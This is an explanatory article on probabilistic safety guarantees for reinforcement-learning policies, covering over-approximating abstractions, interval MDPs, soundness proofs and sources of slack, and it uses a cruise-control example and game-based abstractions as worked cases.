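# What probabilistic guarantees on a policy mean: soundness and conservatism of over-approximating abstractions

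## Policies, Markov models and abstractions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, collects rewards, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more of them. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and reading its thousands of weights does not reveal whether it is safe. Formal verification instead builds a mathematical model of the policy and its surroundings and proves statements about that model. When chance is involved, the statement is usually an upper bound on the probability that something goes wrong.

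Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed such bounds for an adaptive cruise control policy that drives the rear of two cars. The front car keeps a constant 28 metres per second. At each time step, the policy accelerates or decelerates the rear car at 1 metre per second squared. The cars start 3 to 10 metres apart, with the rear car at 26 to 32 metres per second. The policy fails if the rear car ever gets ahead of the front one, which on a real road means a crash. Their lowest bound was 0.031 over 7 time steps.

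The probability of 0.031 comes only from the policy, which draws its action at each step with probabilities that depend on the state. The bound holds for every start state separately, including the least favourable one, so it is not an average over typical starts. It is also not the share of journeys that end in a crash, because the front car in the model never brakes and the figure therefore excludes crashes that begin with its braking.

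It also covers very little time. If the start region contains every combination of the published distances and speeds, its worst case is a 3-metre gap closing at 4 metres per second. Even with full braking at 1 metre per second squared, the cars then collide after about 0.84 seconds. A bound of 0.031 can therefore be correct only if the 7 steps together last less than a second.

### The concrete model

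A state *s* is a list of real numbers that completely describes the situation, which here means the position and speed of each car. The set of actions is finite. A *deterministic* policy π assigns one action π(s) to each state. A *probabilistic* policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the program draws an action according to those probabilities. For example, π(s)(a) might be 0.9 for braking and 0.1 for accelerating. Bacci and Parker mention that random choice can be useful when the environment contains opponents, when a fixed rule cannot break a symmetry, and when a controller must trade off several aims.

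An environment function E gives the state E(s, a) reached one time step after action *a* in state *s*. The model also needs a set of start states and a *failure set* of states that count as unsafe. Together with the policy π, these form a Markov process called the *concrete model*, in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. The probability P(s, s′) of moving from *s* to *s′* is the sum of π(s)(a) over all actions *a* for which E(s, a) = s′, since different actions can lead to the same state.

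Write p(s, k) for the probability of reaching the failure set from *s* within *k* steps. The number *k* is the *horizon*. Three rules fix the value:

- p(s, k) = 1 if *s* is in the failure set;
- p(s, 0) = 0 if *s* is not in the failure set;
- in all other cases, p(s, k) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′, k − 1), where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*.

The last rule averages the failure probability over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose that in state s, with two steps remaining, the policy brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1. After braking, the car cannot fail in the remaining step, but after accelerating it fails in that step with probability 0.3. Then p(s, 2) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

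For a single start state a computer can simply carry this out, since two actions over 7 steps give at most 2⁷ = 128 sequences to follow. The trouble, as Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explained, is that the start region contains infinitely many states, each with its own tree of possible futures. The number a verifier wants is the worst value of p(s, k) over the whole region, in mathematical terms the supremum. (The 2022 paper prints an infimum at this point, which would be the best case. The words around the formula, and the same formula in the 2020 paper, show that it is a slip.)

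### What the two models leave out

The two papers share this framework but differ in the source of randomness. In the 2020 model, the policy is deterministic and the randomness comes from faulty hardware. A *fault model* gives, for each action the policy selects, the probabilities of the action sequences that the machine actually carries out. An action might not happen, or it might "stick" and happen twice. In the experiments, every action stuck with probability 0.2. The 2022 model has no faults, and the policy itself is random.

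| Does the model contain... | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| a policy that chooses at random? | no | yes |
| faulty execution of actions? | yes | no |
| sensor noise? | no | no |
| randomness in the environment's response? | no | no |
| a policy that sees only part of the state? | no | no |

Both models also take the environment function as given. The 2020 paper explicitly describes it as a deterministic model "which we assume to be known". So the policy receives the true state, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

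These were deliberate simplifications. Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), lists noisy sensors, unreliable actuators and random policies as three sources of uncertainty and develops a separate algorithm for each. The 2022 paper adds that its model could easily include other discrete random effects. The effects must be discrete because both models allow each state only finitely many successors. A gust of wind that can have any strength within a range would give a state infinitely many successors, and the sum in the third rule above would have to become an integral.

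### One region, one abstract state

To cope with infinitely many states, a verifier groups them. The cruise-control states can be plotted with the gap between the cars on the horizontal axis and the speed at which the gap closes on the vertical axis, although the full model has more variables. The failure set is the region where the gap is below zero. A box on this plot might contain all the states with a gap of 5 to 6 metres and a closing speed of 1 to 2 metres per second. The abstract model uses a single state to represent the infinitely many concrete states in that box.

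When the car brakes for one time step, every point in the box moves left. Points near the top move further because their gap closes faster, so the box becomes a slanted parallelogram. Upright boxes are easier to store and compare, so the verifier draws the smallest upright box around the parallelogram and uses it as the next abstract state. The new box has corners that the car cannot reach from the old box, but the abstract model treats them as possible states from then on. If any part of a box touches the failure strip, the abstract model counts the whole box as failed.

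A model like this, which allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more, is an *over-approximation*. The 2020 algorithm uses only upright boxes, while the 2022 one can also use octagons and other polyhedra, whose sloping sides can fit a slanted shape more closely.

For boxes, the standard tool is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, let f(x) = x(1 − x), with x anywhere between 0 and 1. Both x and 1 − x lie in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic puts their product in [0, 1] as well. This range is correct but wider than necessary, because f never exceeds 0.25. The calculation allows both factors to be close to 1 at once, which is impossible because they add up to 1.

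Suppose any value above 0.4 counts as a failure. The range [0, 1] contains such values, so the calculation cannot rule out failure, even though f never fails. If we split the range of *x* into quarters and repeat the calculation for each, the highest value we get is 0.375, which rules out failure. Verifiers call this splitting *refinement*.

Interval arithmetic may compute a range that is too wide, but the range always contains every true value. Bacci and Parker place the same requirement on their abstract environment. For each state *s* in a region and each action *a*, the true next state E(s, a) must lie inside the successor region given by the abstract model.

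The general theory is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed for analyzing computer programs. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented it as a single approach to kinds of program analysis that had seemed unrelated. Patrick Cousot's introduction to the field, *Abstract Interpretation*, would call the unnecessary alarm over f a false alarm, which is a report of a possible violation that occurs in no run of the program. No tool can avoid false alarms for all programs, because the underlying question is undecidable (no algorithm answers it correctly in every case), but tools for particular families of programs produce very few or none.

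### Choices, intervals and the adversary

An abstract state does not record where in the box the system is. A deterministic policy may brake in one part of the box and accelerate in another, so the abstract model has to allow both actions. This requires a model more general than a Markov process.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model in which each state offers a set of choices, and each choice has a known probability distribution over next states. In the 2020 abstraction, the verifier divides each box into pieces within which the policy always takes the same action, and each piece becomes one of the choices. The system's true state determines which piece applies, but the verifier assumes that an *adversary* always picks the piece from which failure is most probable.

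With a probabilistic policy, the probability of braking may vary slightly from point to point within one small piece, for example from 0.8 to 0.95. Cutting the piece further narrows this range but doesn't generally reduce it to a single number. The 2022 abstraction is therefore an *interval MDP*, in which each transition has a range of probabilities, or exactly zero if it is impossible. The adversary now picks both the piece and the probabilities, which can lie anywhere in their ranges as long as they add up to 1.

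Suppose the probability of failure is 0.1 after braking and 0.5 after accelerating (these numbers are again invented). The adversary chooses the lowest probability of braking in the range, 0.8, which makes the probability of failure 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. With the highest probability of braking, 0.95, it would be 0.12. The range can be much wider for a large region. Bacci reports that it sometimes stretches from 0 to 1, which gives no information about what the policy does.

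The recursive formula above can solve such a model if it takes the adversary's worst option at each step before averaging. Bacci and Parker prove, for both kinds of abstraction, that the result for a region is at least p(s, k) for every state *s* in it. This property, that every bound from the abstract model holds for the concrete model, is called *soundness*. A bound's *conservatism*, or slack, is its distance from the true value.

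### Three layers and the two steps between them

A number like 0.031 thus involves three different things, and people easily slide from one to another when they talk about it.

The abstract model is a finite object in a computer's memory. For the 0.031 bound, it had 16,899 abstract states. Apart from rounding, 0.031 is the exact probability of failure within 7 steps in this model under the worst-case adversary.

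The concrete model is the Markov process with infinitely many states. Its worst-case failure probability is between 0 and 0.031, but the abstract model alone does not determine where.

The *deployed policy* is the program as it runs on real hardware in a real car. Its crash rate depends on roads, weather, tyres and other drivers. Neither model has variables for any of these.

The step from the abstract model to the concrete model can be proved, because both are mathematical objects with exact definitions. Anyone who doubts the proof can check it line by line.

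No theorem of that kind can relate the concrete model to the deployed policy, because a car on a road has no mathematical definition. Applying the guarantee to the car depends instead on *model validity*, which means that the deployed system behaves only in ways the verified model allows. The model does not allow for a front car that brakes, a wet road on which full braking achieves less than 1 metre per second squared, or a sensor that misreads the gap by half a metre. In each of these cases, the theorem about the concrete model remains correct but does not apply to the car.

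A verifier can respond by enlarging the model, for instance by letting the front car brake at any rate up to some limit. The new theorem covers more of what happens on roads, but its bound is usually higher. It is still a theorem about a model, and somebody has to find out whether real front cars stay within the limit. Measurements, tests and trials can make that assumption more or less credible, but they cannot prove it mathematically.

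## The soundness proof and what the bound says

The proof links the abstract model to the concrete one through an adversary, who may choose anything that the abstract model leaves open. The policy's real behaviour is always one of the options, so the adversary's worst option is at least as bad as what the policy really does. Bacci and Parker state this for probabilistic policies as Theorem 1 of their 2022 paper, under a few conditions on how the verifier builds the abstract model.

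### The conditions and the theorem

Let B be a box, or any other region that serves as an abstract state, and let B₁, B₂ and so on be the pieces into which the verifier cuts it. Two conditions must hold for every piece Bⱼ, every state *s* in that piece and every action *a*:

- The true next state E(s, a) lies, as before, inside the successor region, now written Ê(Bⱼ, a).
- The abstract policy supplies a lower number L(Bⱼ, a) and an upper number U(Bⱼ, a), and the true action probability π(s)(a) lies between them.

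Every start state must lie in some start box, and the pieces of a box must together make up the whole box. A box counts as failed if it contains at least one failure state. When two actions lead from a piece to the same successor region, the interval for that transition runs from the sum of their lower bounds to the sum of their upper bounds.

Write V(B, k) for the worst failure probability that the adversary can bring about from B within *k* steps. The rules mirror those for p(s, k):

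- V(B, k) = 1 if B counts as failed;
- V(B, 0) = 0 if B does not count as failed;
- in all other cases, V(B, k) is the largest value of Σ q(B′) · V(B′, k − 1) that the adversary can reach by choosing a piece of B and then probabilities q(B′) that lie in that piece's intervals and add up to 1.

By Theorem 1, p(s, k) ≤ V(B, k) for every state *s* in B and every horizon *k*. Bacci and Parker call V(B, k) the *max-max* value because they split the adversary into one that picks the piece and one that picks the probabilities, and both maximize the probability of failure.

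### The proof

The proof is by induction on *k*, and the base case is horizon 0. If *s* is a failure state, then B contains a failure state and counts as failed, so both sides equal 1. If *s* is not a failure state, the left side is 0 and the right side cannot be smaller.

Take a horizon *k* of at least 1, and assume that the inequality holds for k − 1, for all states and all boxes. If B counts as failed, V(B, k) is 1 and the inequality holds trivially. Otherwise B contains no failure state, so *s* is not a failure state.

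1. The state *s* lies in some piece Bⱼ, and the adversary may choose that piece. The adversary may also give each action exactly the probability π(s)(a) that the real policy gives it in *s*. These numbers respect the intervals because of the second condition, and they add up to 1 because they are real probabilities.
2. With these choices the adversary obtains Σ π(s)(a) · V(Ê(Bⱼ, a), k − 1), where the sum runs over the actions. By the first condition, E(s, a) lies in Ê(Bⱼ, a). The assumption for k − 1 then makes each V in the sum at least p(E(s, a), k − 1).
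3. The whole sum is therefore at least Σ π(s)(a) · p(E(s, a), k − 1), which equals p(s, k). V(B, k) is the maximum over all the adversary's choices, so it is at least as large as this sum.

The proof in the appendix of the 2022 paper is slightly different and does not quite work, because its adversary gives every transition the upper end of its interval at once. If braking has a probability of 0.8 to 0.95 and accelerating has a probability of 0.05 to 0.2, the upper ends add up to 1.15, but an adversary's probabilities must sum to 1. The theorem still holds, because the adversary can choose the actual action probabilities instead. Bacci and Parker's 2020 proof does not have this problem, because their fault model gives exact probabilities within each piece.

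### Containment, not accuracy

The proof does not depend on how tightly the boxes fit. If every successor region were the whole state space and every interval ran from 0 to 1, both conditions would still hold. The bound would then be 1 for every start and any horizon of at least one step, which is correct for any policy.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) includes the same requirement in its definition of soundness. The paper studies systems with continuous random disturbances, such as a gust of any strength within a range. Its abstraction gives each region of states a set of allowed probability distributions over the next region. The abstraction is sound if the true distribution from every concrete state in a region belongs to that region's set, which may also contain other distributions. In the paper's worked example, the disturbance falls into five equally likely ranges,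 and the strongest range always carries the system into one of two particular regions. The true probability of landing in one of the two is therefore at least 1/5. The probability intervals for the individual regions still allow a distribution that gives both regions probability zero. The abstraction is sound even though it allows this impossible distribution.

If the successor region is too small and leaves out the true next state, even by a tiny margin, the proof fails because the induction assumption does not cover that state. A model that predicts the next state to within a millimetre therefore satisfies the first condition only if the verifier enlarges the region by a millimetre.

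Bacci and Parker's 2022 paper contains an example relevant to the second condition. The policy network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The upper bound on the probability of braking should combine the highest possible score for braking with the lowest possible scores for the other actions. The printed formula instead uses 1 minus the lowest score for the other actions. If there are two actions and both scores are always 0, the policy brakes with probability 0.5, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. This may well be only a misprint, but a program that used the formula as printed could produce bounds that are too low, and Theorem 1 would not apply to them.

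### Two states in one box

A small model shows how a sound bound can be too high. From state a₁, the system fails in the next step with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves to a₂, where it stays forever without failing. Over two steps, the true failure probability is 0.1 from a₁ and 0 from a₂.

A verifier now merges a₁ and a₂ into one abstract state A, with one piece for each. The first piece leads to failure with probability 0.1 and back to A with probability 0.9. The second always leads back to A. Over one step, the adversary's best choice is the first piece, which gives a failure probability of 0.1. Over two steps, the adversary chooses the first piece both times, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

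The bound of 0.19 is sound because it lies above both true values, but it assumes a sequence of states that no concrete run can follow. The adversary places the system in a₁ at the first step and, if the system survives, in a₁ again at the second, when it must be in a₂. The adversary can do this because the abstract state doesn't distinguish a₁ from a₂. The gap between the bound and the true values grows with every further step.

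A lower bound would also help, because the slack in the upper bound can be no larger than the gap between the two. The *min-min* value, for which both choosers try to avoid failure, is a lower bound. In the example they always choose the second piece, and the value is 0. The proof is the one above with the inequalities reversed, because the real behaviour is one of the options and the option least likely to lead to failure is therefore at most as bad. For the upper bound, a box counts as failed if it contains any failure state, but for the lower bound it may count as failed only if all its states are failure states. Otherwise, a safe state in a box that also contains failure states would wrongly be given a lower bound of 1.

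The *max-min* value looks like a lower bound and isn't one. Here the first chooser picks the worst piece and the second picks the mildest probabilities within it. Bacci and Parker warn that the result is not necessarily a lower bound on the failure probability, and the merged states show why. All the intervals there are single numbers, so the second chooser has nothing to decide, and the max-min value is 0.19 as well. That is higher than both true values. The earlier braking example, with failure probabilities of 0.1 after braking and 0.5 after accelerating, goes the other way:

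| | Two merged states, two steps | Braking with probability 0.8 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 and 0.1 | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Max-max | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Max-min | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Min-min | 0 | 0.12 |

The max-min value can thus lie above every true value in a box or at the bottom of their range, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell which. Bacci and Parker suggest using it to identify where refinement might help, which requires no guarantee.

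### Finding the worst distribution

The third rule for V(B, k) asks for a maximum over infinitely many distributions, but a few additions are enough to find it. The adversary first gives every successor the lower end of its probability interval. These lower ends usually add up to less than 1, so some probability is left over. The adversary adds this remainder to the most dangerous successor until it reaches its upper end, then to the next most dangerous, and so on until nothing is left.

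Suppose a piece has three possible successors X, Y and Z with these invented numbers:

| Successor | Failure probability from there | Interval | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Z | 0 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |

The lower ends add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4. X can take 0.3 of that, Y gets the remaining 0.1, and Z stays at its minimum. The resulting failure probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26. The mildest distribution reverses the order, so all of the 0.4 goes to Z and the failure probability drops to 0.09.

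*Robust value iteration* repeats this calculation for every piece of every abstract state, keeps the worst piece for each, and works up from horizon 0 to horizon *k*. Bacci and Parker take the method from Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2012). *Robust control of uncertain Markov Decision Processes with temporal logic specifications* uses it to design the controller with the best guaranteed chance of success when the system's transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set. The max-min value is meaningful there because the designer chooses the actions, and the minimum covers the worst case over the possible transition probabilities. In the abstraction of a finished policy, the system's position determines both the piece and the exact action probabilities. The max-min value treats these as opposing choices, which don't exist in the concrete model, so it doesn't bound anything.

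Probability intervals predate deep reinforcement learning. In *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, Jonsson and Larsen (1991) wrote specifications whose transitions carry sets of allowed probabilities, and defined what it means for a process to satisfy one. We can read an abstract model as such a specification. Many concrete models satisfy it, and V bounds the failure probability of all of them. A verifier who knows only V can't tell whether the policy's failure probability is among the lowest or the highest of these.

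In *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) proposed using intervals to express either doubt about a parameter or variation among states that a modeller has merged. In the journal article *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, they already call a range of values "sound" if it holds for every exact MDP that the intervals allow. An unknown parameter, such as the failure rate of a motor, may be a single fixed number, but the probability for merged states can differ at every visit because the system may return to a different point of the box. The adversary in Theorem 1 must therefore be free to choose again at each visit.

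### Games with two kinds of choice

So far the concrete model has contained no open choices, because the policy and its random draws determine everything that happens. Letting the driver of the front car brake at any time adds one. The probability of braking is unknown, so the bound must hold however the driver behaves. The concrete model then leaves only the driver's decision open, while the abstract model also leaves open the position of the system within its box.

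An ordinary MDP abstraction hands both decisions to the same adversary. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, give them to two players instead. Player 1 picks a concrete state from the box, and player 2 then picks one of the choices that really exist in that state. Chance determines the next box, and player 1 moves again. Depending on what each player wants, the game has four values, and each of them bounds something in the concrete model:

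| Position in the box (player 1) | Real choices (player 2) | The value is... |
|---|---|---|
| towards failure | towards failure | an upper bound on the maximum failure probability |
| away from failure | towards failure | a lower bound on the maximum failure probability |
| towards failure | away from failure | an upper bound on the minimum failure probability |
| away from failure | away from failure | a lower bound on the minimum failure probability |

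In the cruise-control case, the maximum is the failure probability with the most dangerous front driver, and the minimum is the failure probability with the least dangerous one. A safety check needs the maximum, and the game gives a lower and an upper bound on it.

Kwiatkowska and her colleagues give a small example in which the true minimum probability of reaching a set of states is 15/19, about 0.79, and the true maximum is 18/19, about 0.95. The game gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.89 on the minimum, and 0.89 and 1 on the maximum. If a single adversary made both kinds of choice, the analysis would show only that both values lie between 0.7 and 1. They also describe an extreme case in which the minimum is close to 0 and the maximum is close to 1. A single pair of bounds then covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and the verifier cannot tell whether the abstraction is bad or the system's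 behaviour really does vary that much.

They also applied the method to Zeroconf, a protocol in which a new device on a local network picks an address at random and asks the other devices whether it is in use. With 8 devices already present and 32 possible addresses, the concrete model has 432,185 states and the abstraction has 881. The true probability that the device ends up with a free address is 0.99996896, and the lower bound from the game is 0.99985420. These differ by only about 0.00011, but the true probability of failure is about 0.000031 and its upper bound is about 0.000146, nearly five times as much. Whether such a bound is tight depends on whether the user cares about the absolute difference or the ratio, and for rare accidents it is usually the ratio.

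*A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) also shows that a finer partition of the states never gives looser bounds. The proof resembles the one above, in that the players in the coarser game can imitate whatever the players do in the finer game, with the same result. Soundness follows as a special case, because the finest partition puts each state in its own box and so is the concrete model. The theorem assumes that every concrete state belongs to exactly one abstract state, so it does not automatically apply to the regions in the 2022 paper, which can overlap.

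If the concrete model contains no open choices, player 2 has no decisions to make, so its maximum and minimum coincide. The four values then reduce to two, the max-max and min-min values of the two merged states.

### What a bound decides

A verification task usually sets a threshold for the failure probability, such as 0.05 from any starting state. If the bound for every start box does not exceed the threshold, the concrete model meets the requirement, leaving aside rounding and stopping errors in the software. The cruise-control policy's bound of 0.031 meets a threshold of 0.05.

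The bound does not settle whether the model meets a threshold of 0.01. A bound above the threshold is not evidence of danger, though people often read it that way. With the two merged states, the bound is 0.19 and the worst true value is 0.1. The model therefore meets a threshold of 0.15 and violates a threshold of 0.05, but the bound exceeds both, so the bound alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

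A verifier can refute a requirement with a lower bound above the threshold. The min-min value is a lower bound, but it is often as uninformative as the 0 in the example. A single start state that violates the requirement is also enough, and a program can calculate p(s, 7) directly for any one start state. If the result is 0.02 for some start state, the cruise-control model fails the 0.01 requirement. Finding a thousand start states below 0.01 does not settle whether the model meets the requirement, because infinitely many remain unchecked.

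Verification without probabilities follows a similar routine. Kattenbelt and colleagues describe how a property that holds in the abstract model also holds in the concrete one, but when the abstract model violates the property, the tool must check whether the concrete model can produce the violating run. If it can, the property is refuted. If it can't, the abstraction is too coarse and the tool refines it. With probabilities, a single run is not enough to refute a property, because the property concerns the total probability of many runs.

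Parts of an undecided region may still be provably safe. Bacci and Parker also use their 2020 method to collect the start boxes whose own bound is below the threshold. Every state in those boxes is safe by the chosen standard, but the collection may leave out safe states whose boxes have loose bounds. A bound of 0 is exact because a probability can't be lower, so failure within the horizon is impossible in the concrete model.

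### One start, one run, k steps

The bound holds for the worst start state, so it also holds for the overall failure probability under any distribution of start states. For the same reason, it shouldn't be compared directly with a failure rate from simulated runs. A policy that fails in 1 of 1,000 random starts may have a start from which it always fails, in which case its bound must be 1.

The bound also covers only one run. If it is 0.001 per run, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 independent runs can be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. To keep that probability at or below 1%, the bound per run would have to be about 0.00001.

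The figure of 0.63 assumes that each run draws its own independent random numbers. Without independence, we can only bound the probability of any failure by adding the 1,000 individual bounds, which gives an uninformative bound of 1. If 1,000 cars start from the same state and share the same random numbers, either all of them crash or none do. The probability of any crash is then at most 0.001, but a crash involves all 1,000 cars. The expected number of failures is at most 1 in all these cases.

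The last limit is the horizon. A bound for 7 steps does not cover step 8. It can be applied to each 7-step window of a longer journey if every run that survives a window ends inside S₀, the region of start states for which the bound holds. With a bound of *p* per window, the probability of a failure within *m* windows is then at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. This is the same formula as for independent runs, but it does not require independence, because in a Markov process the past affects the future only through the present state, and the bound holds for every state in S₀.

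A verifier can check the condition and calculate the bound together if the rule for horizon 0 is changed so that V(B, 0) is 0 when B lies wholly inside S₀ and 1 otherwise. The same proof then shows that V(B, k) bounds the probability that the system either fails within the window or ends it outside S₀. If *r* is the highest such bound over all start boxes, the probability of a failure within *m* windows is at most 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ, even if some runs leave the region.

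The cruise-control bound doesn't meet the condition. If the start region includes a 3-metre gap closing at 4 metres per second, the gap is still closing at more than 3 metres per second after 7 steps of even full braking, because those steps last less than a second. Any run from that state that stays safe for all 7 steps therefore ends with a gap below 3 metres, outside the region. So the 7-step bound of 0.031 doesn't imply a 14-step bound of 1 − 0.969², or about 0.061.

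A more suitable region can be defined using the braking distance. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, a car that is closing at speed *v* needs v²/2 metres to stop closing, which is 8 metres for v = 4. The region contains all states in which the gap is at least that long and all states in which the rear car is no faster than the front one. A car that always brakes fully while it is closing never leaves this region. A random policy can leave it by accelerating at the edge, after which braking can't prevent a crash. For such a policy, *r* has to include the probability of accelerating at the edge, even when the crash happens in a later window.

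## Why the bounds exceed the true probabilities

The soundness proof requires only that the adversary have an option that copies the policy. The bound is too high when the adversary also has an option that leads to failure more often than the policy ever does. Abstractions create such options in several ways, and a small model is enough to quantify the effect of each.

### Merged states

In the earlier model with the merged states a₁ and a₂, the adversary can put the system back in a₁ at every step, where it fails with probability 0.1. The bound over *k* steps is therefore 1 − 0.9ᵏ:

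| Steps | True worst case | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.88 |

The bound tends to 1 as the horizon grows, although the concrete system is perfectly safe after the first step. If the verifier splits A back into a₁ and a₂, the bound is 0.1 at every horizon.

Merging does not loosen the bounds if all the states in a box have the same probability of moving to each box, because the adversary then gains nothing by choosing a position. In a continuous state space, neighbouring states usually have only similar probabilities, so merging replaces exact probabilities with ranges. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which one state moves to a particular successor with probability 0.1 and another state never does. After merging, the probability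 lies between 0 and 0.1.

Using the average, 0.05, would avoid the slack, but Schmidt and colleagues show that averaging gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. In their counterexample, the true maximum probability of reaching a target is 0.6. Averaging over two merged states gives 0.5, and averaging over three gives 1. If the target were a crash, 0.5 would understate the risk.

Merging also lets the adversary choose a state after the policy's random choice, when it should have to choose before. Suppose a start box contains two states, u and v, and the policy brakes or accelerates with probability 0.5 each. From u, the system fails in the second step if the policy braked in the first. From v, it fails if the policy accelerated. The true failure probability is 0.5 from either state. In the abstract model, the box that follows braking contains a state that came from u, and the box that follows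 accelerating contains one that came from v. The adversary can pick the state that is about to fail in either box, so the bound is 1.

*Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri, 2026) studies models with countdown timers that start at random values. The order in which the timers run out decides what happens next. The abstraction draws an interval for each timer with the correct probability but lets an adversary choose the exact value inside it. The paper names two sources of over-approximation: the adversary picks a value that the real system would draw at random, and it can wait to pick until a timer is about to run out, when it knows more. The paper compares this to guessing a coin toss after seeing the coin, which lets the guesser always be right instead of half the time.

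In one of their examples, one timer starts at a value chosen uniformly between 3 and 4, and another at a value chosen uniformly between 0 and 4. The first timer runs out before the second with probability 1/8, because the second must start above 3, which has probability 1/4, and then also above the first, which has probability 1/2. If the abstraction divides the second timer's range into 0 to 2 and 2 to 4, the bound is 1/2, because the upper interval comes up with probability 1/2 and the adversary can then always choose values that make the first timer run out first.

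### Probabilities that change from step to step

When an abstraction merges states, the analysis must let an adversary choose new probabilities at every step. This loosens the bounds when the unknown quantity is actually one fixed number.

Suppose a policy takes a risky action with a fixed but unknown probability *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, and the system fails if exactly one of its first two actions is risky. The true failure probability is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.5. In the interval model, the adversary can react to the first action, lowering *p* to 0.4 if it was risky and raising *p* to 0.6 if it was safe. In both cases the second action differs from the first with probability 0.6, so the bound is 0.6. Most of the excess comes from reacting to the first action, because an adversary that can change *p* between steps but cannot see that action can reach only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 =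 0.52, by using 0.6 and then 0.4 or the reverse.

Definitions differ on whether the adversary may change its choice over time. In the *static* reading, which Schmidt and colleagues use, an interval MDP is a set of ordinary MDPs, one of which is the true one throughout. In Gracia and Lahijanian's definition, the adversary's choice may depend on the time step as well as the state. Both readings give the same worst-case probability of ever failing over an unlimited horizon, because the adversary does no better by changing its choice between visits to the same state. With a finite horizon, the two values can differ, since the most dangerous choice may depend on how many steps remain.

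However, the static reading does not remove the slack in the example. Recognizing "exactly one risky action" requires separate states for "none yet" and "one already", and a static adversary can fix *p* at 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Only a model in which both states share the same *p* gives 0.5. The recursive rule cannot solve such a model, because it finds the worst value for each state separately.

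Letting the adversary change *p* at each step adds no slack when a higher *p* is worse in every state. If a component fails at each step with a fixed probability between 0.01 and 0.02, the adversary always chooses 0.02, and the bound 1 − 0.98ᵏ over *k* steps is the true worst case. When a higher *p* is worse in some states and better in others, the slack compounds. Suppose a policy takes the risky action with probability *p* and the safe one otherwise, and failure requires the two to alternate for 20 steps. With a fixed *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, this has probability at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. An adversary that switches between 0.6 and 0.4 raises it to 0.36¹⁰, which is about 38 times as much.

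### Lost links between successors

The separate probability ranges in an interval MDP do not record how the true probabilities are linked.

Suppose a pole-balancing policy pushes left with probability *t*, pushes right with probability *t* and otherwise does nothing, where *t* varies between 0.1 and 0.3 within a region. Let the failure probability be 1 after a left push, 0 after a right push and 0.5 after doing nothing. The true failure probability is t + 0.5(1 − 2t), which is 0.5 for every *t*. The intervals are 0.1 to 0.3 for each push and 0.4 to 0.8 for doing nothing. They omit the constraint that both pushes are equally likely, so the adversary can push left with probability 0.3, push right with probability 0.1 and do nothing with probability 0.6. This gives a bound of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. With only two actions this cannot happen, because the probabilities add up to 1 and each determines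 the other.

Gracia and Lahijanian's example shows the same loss for random disturbances. It has six regions, s₁ to s₆, and five equally likely ranges of disturbance. From s₁, the first range carries the system into s₁ or s₂, the second into s₂ or s₃, and so on up to the fifth, into s₅ or s₆. Only one range can lead to s₁ and only one to s₆, so each of these regions has a probability of at most 1/5. Each of the other four can be reached under two ranges, so its probability is at most 2/5. No range is certain to lead to any one region, so all the lower bounds are 0.

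These intervals allow the adversary to give probability 1/5 to s₁ and 2/5 each to s₂ and s₃. No state in s₁ produces this distribution, because the fourth and fifth ranges always carry the system beyond s₃. One remedy is to add limits for groups of regions. A *two-layer* interval MDP, from earlier work, does this for groups that do not overlap, such as {s₁, s₂}, {s₃, s₄} and {s₅, s₆}. The group {s₅, s₆} now has a probability of at least 1/5, which excludes the distribution above. But the fourth range always leads to s₄ or s₅, and because these regions belong to different groups, the adversary can still give both probability zero.

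Gracia and Lahijanian introduce *multi-interval MDPs*, whose groups, called clusters, may overlap. The lower limit for a cluster is the total probability of the disturbance ranges that always lead into it, and the upper limit is the total probability of those that can lead into it. They also adapt the existing *set-valued MDP*, in which a disturbance range is first drawn with its exact probability, and the adversary then picks a successor from the regions the system can reach under that range.

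The difference shows in the range of failure probabilities that each model allows from s₁, if the listed regions count as failed and the others are safe:

| Failed regions | Interval MDP | Two-layer | Multi-interval, overlapping clusters | Set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₅ and s₆ | 0 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| s₄ and s₅ | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

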